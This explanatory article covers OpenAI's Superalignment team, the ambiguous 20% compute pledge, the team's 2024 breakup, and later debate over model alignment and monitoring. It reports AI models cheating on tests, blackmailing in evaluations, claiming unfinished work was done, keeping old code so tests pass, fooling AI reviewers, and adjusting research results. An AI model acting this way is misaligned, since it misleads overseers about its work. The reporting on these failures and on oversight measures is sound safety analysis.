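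Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help train models for "fuzzy" tasks, such as planning a research project, where success is hard to define. Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. He did not think this ruled out an automated researcher. Many parts of alignment research have measures of progress, and for others people could write detailed marking criteria and revise them when models found ways to cheat. Models with poor judgment could also try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments to check the results.

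Agents can expose lucky results by repeating experiments, but even consistent results cannot show whether a method will stay safe in a much more capable system.

### The dispute over current models

Leike was optimistic in 2026 largely because models had improved over the previous year. Early in 2025, several models trained heavily with reinforcement learning lied or cheated on tests, and he was worried enough to write an internal memo about it. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did much better in automated alignment audits than the models Anthropic had released in May. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, fairly simple additions to the training data had nearly eliminated one group of serious failures, including blackmail by AI agents. Claude was also writing nearly all of his team's research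 code. Leike concluded that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight".

This evidence is limited because it comes from what Leike called "easy mode", when researchers can still read what models produce and see what went wrong. Once they can't, he wrote, the work will feel like optimising for a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He called this the hard problem of alignment and said it was unsolved.

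Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, gave more weight to what remained unsolved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he agreed that most current models were fairly well aligned, but argued that they had not yet posed the difficult versions of the problem. The misaligned models found so far had been easy to catch, often because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. He worried most about training AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because such training rewards gaining resources and influence. In early 2024, he had put the chance that this would become a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. By late 2025, companies had done little training of that kind.

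Hubinger supported building an automated researcher but thought people should keep working on the hard problems themselves. If they didn't, they would not know what to ask it for or how to judge its answers. He also thought a race between companies might leave the automated researcher too little time.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt disputed that current models were well aligned even in ordinary work. He had used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for months on large, difficult projects, and he reported that they often left out the harder parts of a task, claimed to have finished and played down problems. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a new way of running its tasks. The model added new functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It described this as a deliberate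 choice to keep the old versions available. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said that it had not.

Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task. A second AI acting as reviewer helped, but the first model's misleading reports sometimes fooled it, especially when nobody had told it what kind of cheating to look for. Greenblatt suspected that training had rewarded work for looking successful when the grader could not tell whether it was. Leike described this problem with RLHF in 2023, and it now appears in the sort of work an automated researcher would do.

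This is one person's experience, and Greenblatt acknowledged that he used the models in unusually demanding ways. He did not think they were deliberately sabotaging his work, and earlier in 2026 he had told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected. In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI company employee accepted his observations but thought the post missed some good news. The employee argued that current models did not scheme against their overseers and generally admitted mistakes when asked. Another commenter quoted the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who had found Claude adjusting results to make a paper's plots look right.

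An admission only helps if somebody knows to ask, which is difficult when thousands of agents are producing research. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he had seen would be much less common within a year on tasks like his. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. Those tasks include the research on superhuman systems that Leike wanted an automated researcher to do.

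## The computing pledge and the end of the team

Leike's plan needed a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. Testing an oversight method on a large model often means training that model several times, and running thousands of automated researchers takes chips too. Chips were scarce in 2023, and any that went to the Superalignment team were unavailable for ChatGPT or the next model. OpenAI therefore made a public pledge in its July 2023 announcement, committing "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to work on aligning superintelligence. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reports that Leike commented on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

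### What a fifth could mean

The words "to date" tie the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so later purchases did not increase the amount promised. In a hypothetical example, OpenAI has 100 units of compute in 2023 and triples its total each year. If alignment gets a fifth of the 2023 total, or 20 units, every year, its share falls from 20% to 6.7%, then 2.2%, then 0.7%.

The announcement's phrase "over the next four years" could also mean 20 units in total, or 5 a year. A much more generous reading, without "to date", would give alignment a fifth of all the compute OpenAI has each year.

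| Reading | 2023 (100 units) | 2024 (300) | 2025 (900) | 2026 (2,700) | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 20 units spread over four years | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| A fifth of all compute each year | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

The largest total is forty times the smallest. The phrase "to date" seems to rule out the largest, since it would be pointless if OpenAI had meant a share of all its future compute. The wording does not make clear whether the company meant 20 units a year or 20 altogether. "Secured" is also vague, because it might include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

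Leike kept the limit when he talked to AXRP, referring to the compute secured so far, and The Decoder also kept it, writing of "today's secured computing power". Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours dropped it when he introduced his interview with Leike, speaking of "over 20% of their computational resources". The South China Morning Post blurred it by describing a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could be taken to include future purchases. Someone who relied on either of these last two versions might well have expected the 800 units.

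OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, although Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, wrote that it would go to the Superalignment team. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute, including by scaling methods up to deployment. Under that wording, OpenAI could count other teams' work towards the 20% and give the Superalignment team much less than that without breaking its promise.

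### The departures of May 2024

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. Altman returned after the staff rebelled, and Sutskever left the board. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites unnamed sources who said Sutskever never came back to work and had no part in directing Superalignment after that month, although according to some reports he led it remotely.

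Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence "that is both safe and beneficial", as Fortune (2024) reported. Leike resigned within days. On 17 May he wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute for its research.

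Leike's complaint went beyond his own team's budget. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and the effects on society. He did not think the company was on course to get these right. But he gave no figure for the compute his team had received and did not publicly accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20% pledge.

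Altman replied that he was very sad to see Leike leave and that "he's right we have a lot more to do", according to The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*. He did not mention compute. In a longer post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make future, more powerful models safe. If he was right, the two sides also disagreed about the purpose of safety research, since the Superalignment team existed because of models that nobody could test yet.

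After Leike's resignation, OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. The team had lasted about ten months of its planned four years. Holmes recounts in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm. A reasonable argument for this is that researchers who work beside the people training a model can get their methods into it sooner. Holmes nevertheless thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers spread across a company also have no team leader to ask for chips on their behalf.

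### What Fortune's sources said

Kahn's investigation appeared in Fortune on 21 May 2024. He had spoken to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter.

Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings. The sources said the leadership routinely refused the team's requests, even though the team's total compute was well below the promised amount. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, were involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

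One source said OpenAI had never given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last schedule, nobody could have shown before the final year that OpenAI had broken its promise, and the company dissolved the team long before then. The same source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team published some research, including the weak-to-strong experiments.

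Five sources said the team's trouble getting compute got worse after the board crisis, while one said it had affected the team from the start. The first account fits the sources' explanation that Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. If the second is right, OpenAI was failing to provide the compute even while its chief scientist was leading the team.

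These people stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this provision, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing its paperwork. Anonymity makes the sources harder to assess, and people close to a team may well think it deserved more. Still, they agreed on the main point, and Leike had complained about compute under his own name. Together, their accounts and his complaint are fairly strong evidence that the team got much less than 20%, though Kahn's article gives no figure for its actual share.

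Tech Brew reported in April 2026 that, according to a New Yorker investigation, the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. gentic.news attributes this estimate to sources close to the team. In the invented example, even the smallest version of the pledge, spread evenly, gives alignment 5% in the first year, so 1% to 2% would fit the pledge only if most of the compute came at the end. The comparison is rough, because the percentage depends on whether the total is OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or the larger amount it had later. If the estimate counts chips, it also overstates the team's share of computing power, since older chips do less work.

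### Leike at Anthropic

Leike moved to Anthropic, where he was helping to lead alignment work when TIME profiled him later in 2024. He told the magazine that researchers had made good progress over the past year, particularly on scalable oversight. He also said that smaller, trusted models would increasingly automate the alignment of larger ones, the same plan he had described at OpenAI. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists him as Anthropic's head of alignment in 2026.

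Some of the research Leike had wanted compute for has since become cheap. For example, almost any AI company could have afforded to run the Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong generalization in 2026. But those agents experimented on small models, and testing whether a method works on the largest ones still takes a large share of a company's chips.

### OpenAI after Superalignment

In August 2024, Altman said that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", TIME reported. This resembles the 2023 pledge, but it is larger if it covers all of OpenAI's compute. In the invented example, a fifth of the 2024 stock is 60 units instead of 20. The new pledge also covers a much broader category of work. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI had treated work on misuse and the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate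 from Superalignment. Under the new wording, it could count all of that work and keep the promise without giving any compute to work on superintelligence.

The following month, OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, but this team was not a successor to Superalignment. Its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. This mostly meant explaining the mission to employees and the public, although Data Phoenix reports that the team was also supposed to keep the company's internal operations consistent with it. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam the company's "chief futurist".

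The company also had a separate Alignment team doing technical research. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a news report from February 2026, quotes a job advertisement in which OpenAI describes that team's work as developing ways to make AI follow human intent, including in adversarial and high-stakes situations. That work is much closer to what Leike's team had done. The end of Mission Alignment is therefore weak evidence of how much alignment research OpenAI was doing.

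By September 2026, OpenAI had made the automated researcher a company-wide goal. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, listed building one and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" as part of the first of OpenAI's three priorities. He also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for the automated researcher, which is to work on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Because the same system is meant to do both, it is hard to say how much of the compute used to build it counts toward alignment.

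A 20% figure unrelated to the 2023 pledge appears in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring of powerful models during training and testing, and estimated that this adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can see. OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

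Monitoring is useful, but the computing it uses is part of operating powerful models, not research into how to align future ones. It would still presumably count towards Altman's 2024 promise. If OpenAI monitored all its computing at that rate, it would use 20 units on monitoring for every 100 it monitored, so monitoring would take up a sixth of the total. That would nearly meet a 20% target for safety without any alignment research. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it was continuing to "invest aggressively in alignment research", but did not say how much compute or how many staff this involved.

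### Whether anyone outside can check

People outside OpenAI cannot check either Altman's promise or the 2023 pledge from public information. They would need to know how much compute the company has, which jobs it counts as safety or alignment work, and how much compute each job used.

OpenAI keeps some records of this kind. In September 2026, it published figures on how its chip allocation changed after it moved its Astra model into more secure environments. The share going to Astra-class models fell 59.2% in a week, while the allocation to other classes rose 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These figures sort chips by model, not purpose, so they don't show how much went to alignment. But since OpenAI can produce them, it could probably also publish a figure for alignment research if it first decided what to count.

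OpenAI's more recent commitments are mostly about procedures. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. They include training without an internet connection and a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35-second limit is much easier to check than a share of compute, because an inspector with access can ask for a stop and time it.

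Some inspectors may get that access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from the inside. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The assessors could show whether some of the new safeguards work, if OpenAI lets them see enough and publish their findings. Their announced tasks do not include auditing how the company divides its chips.
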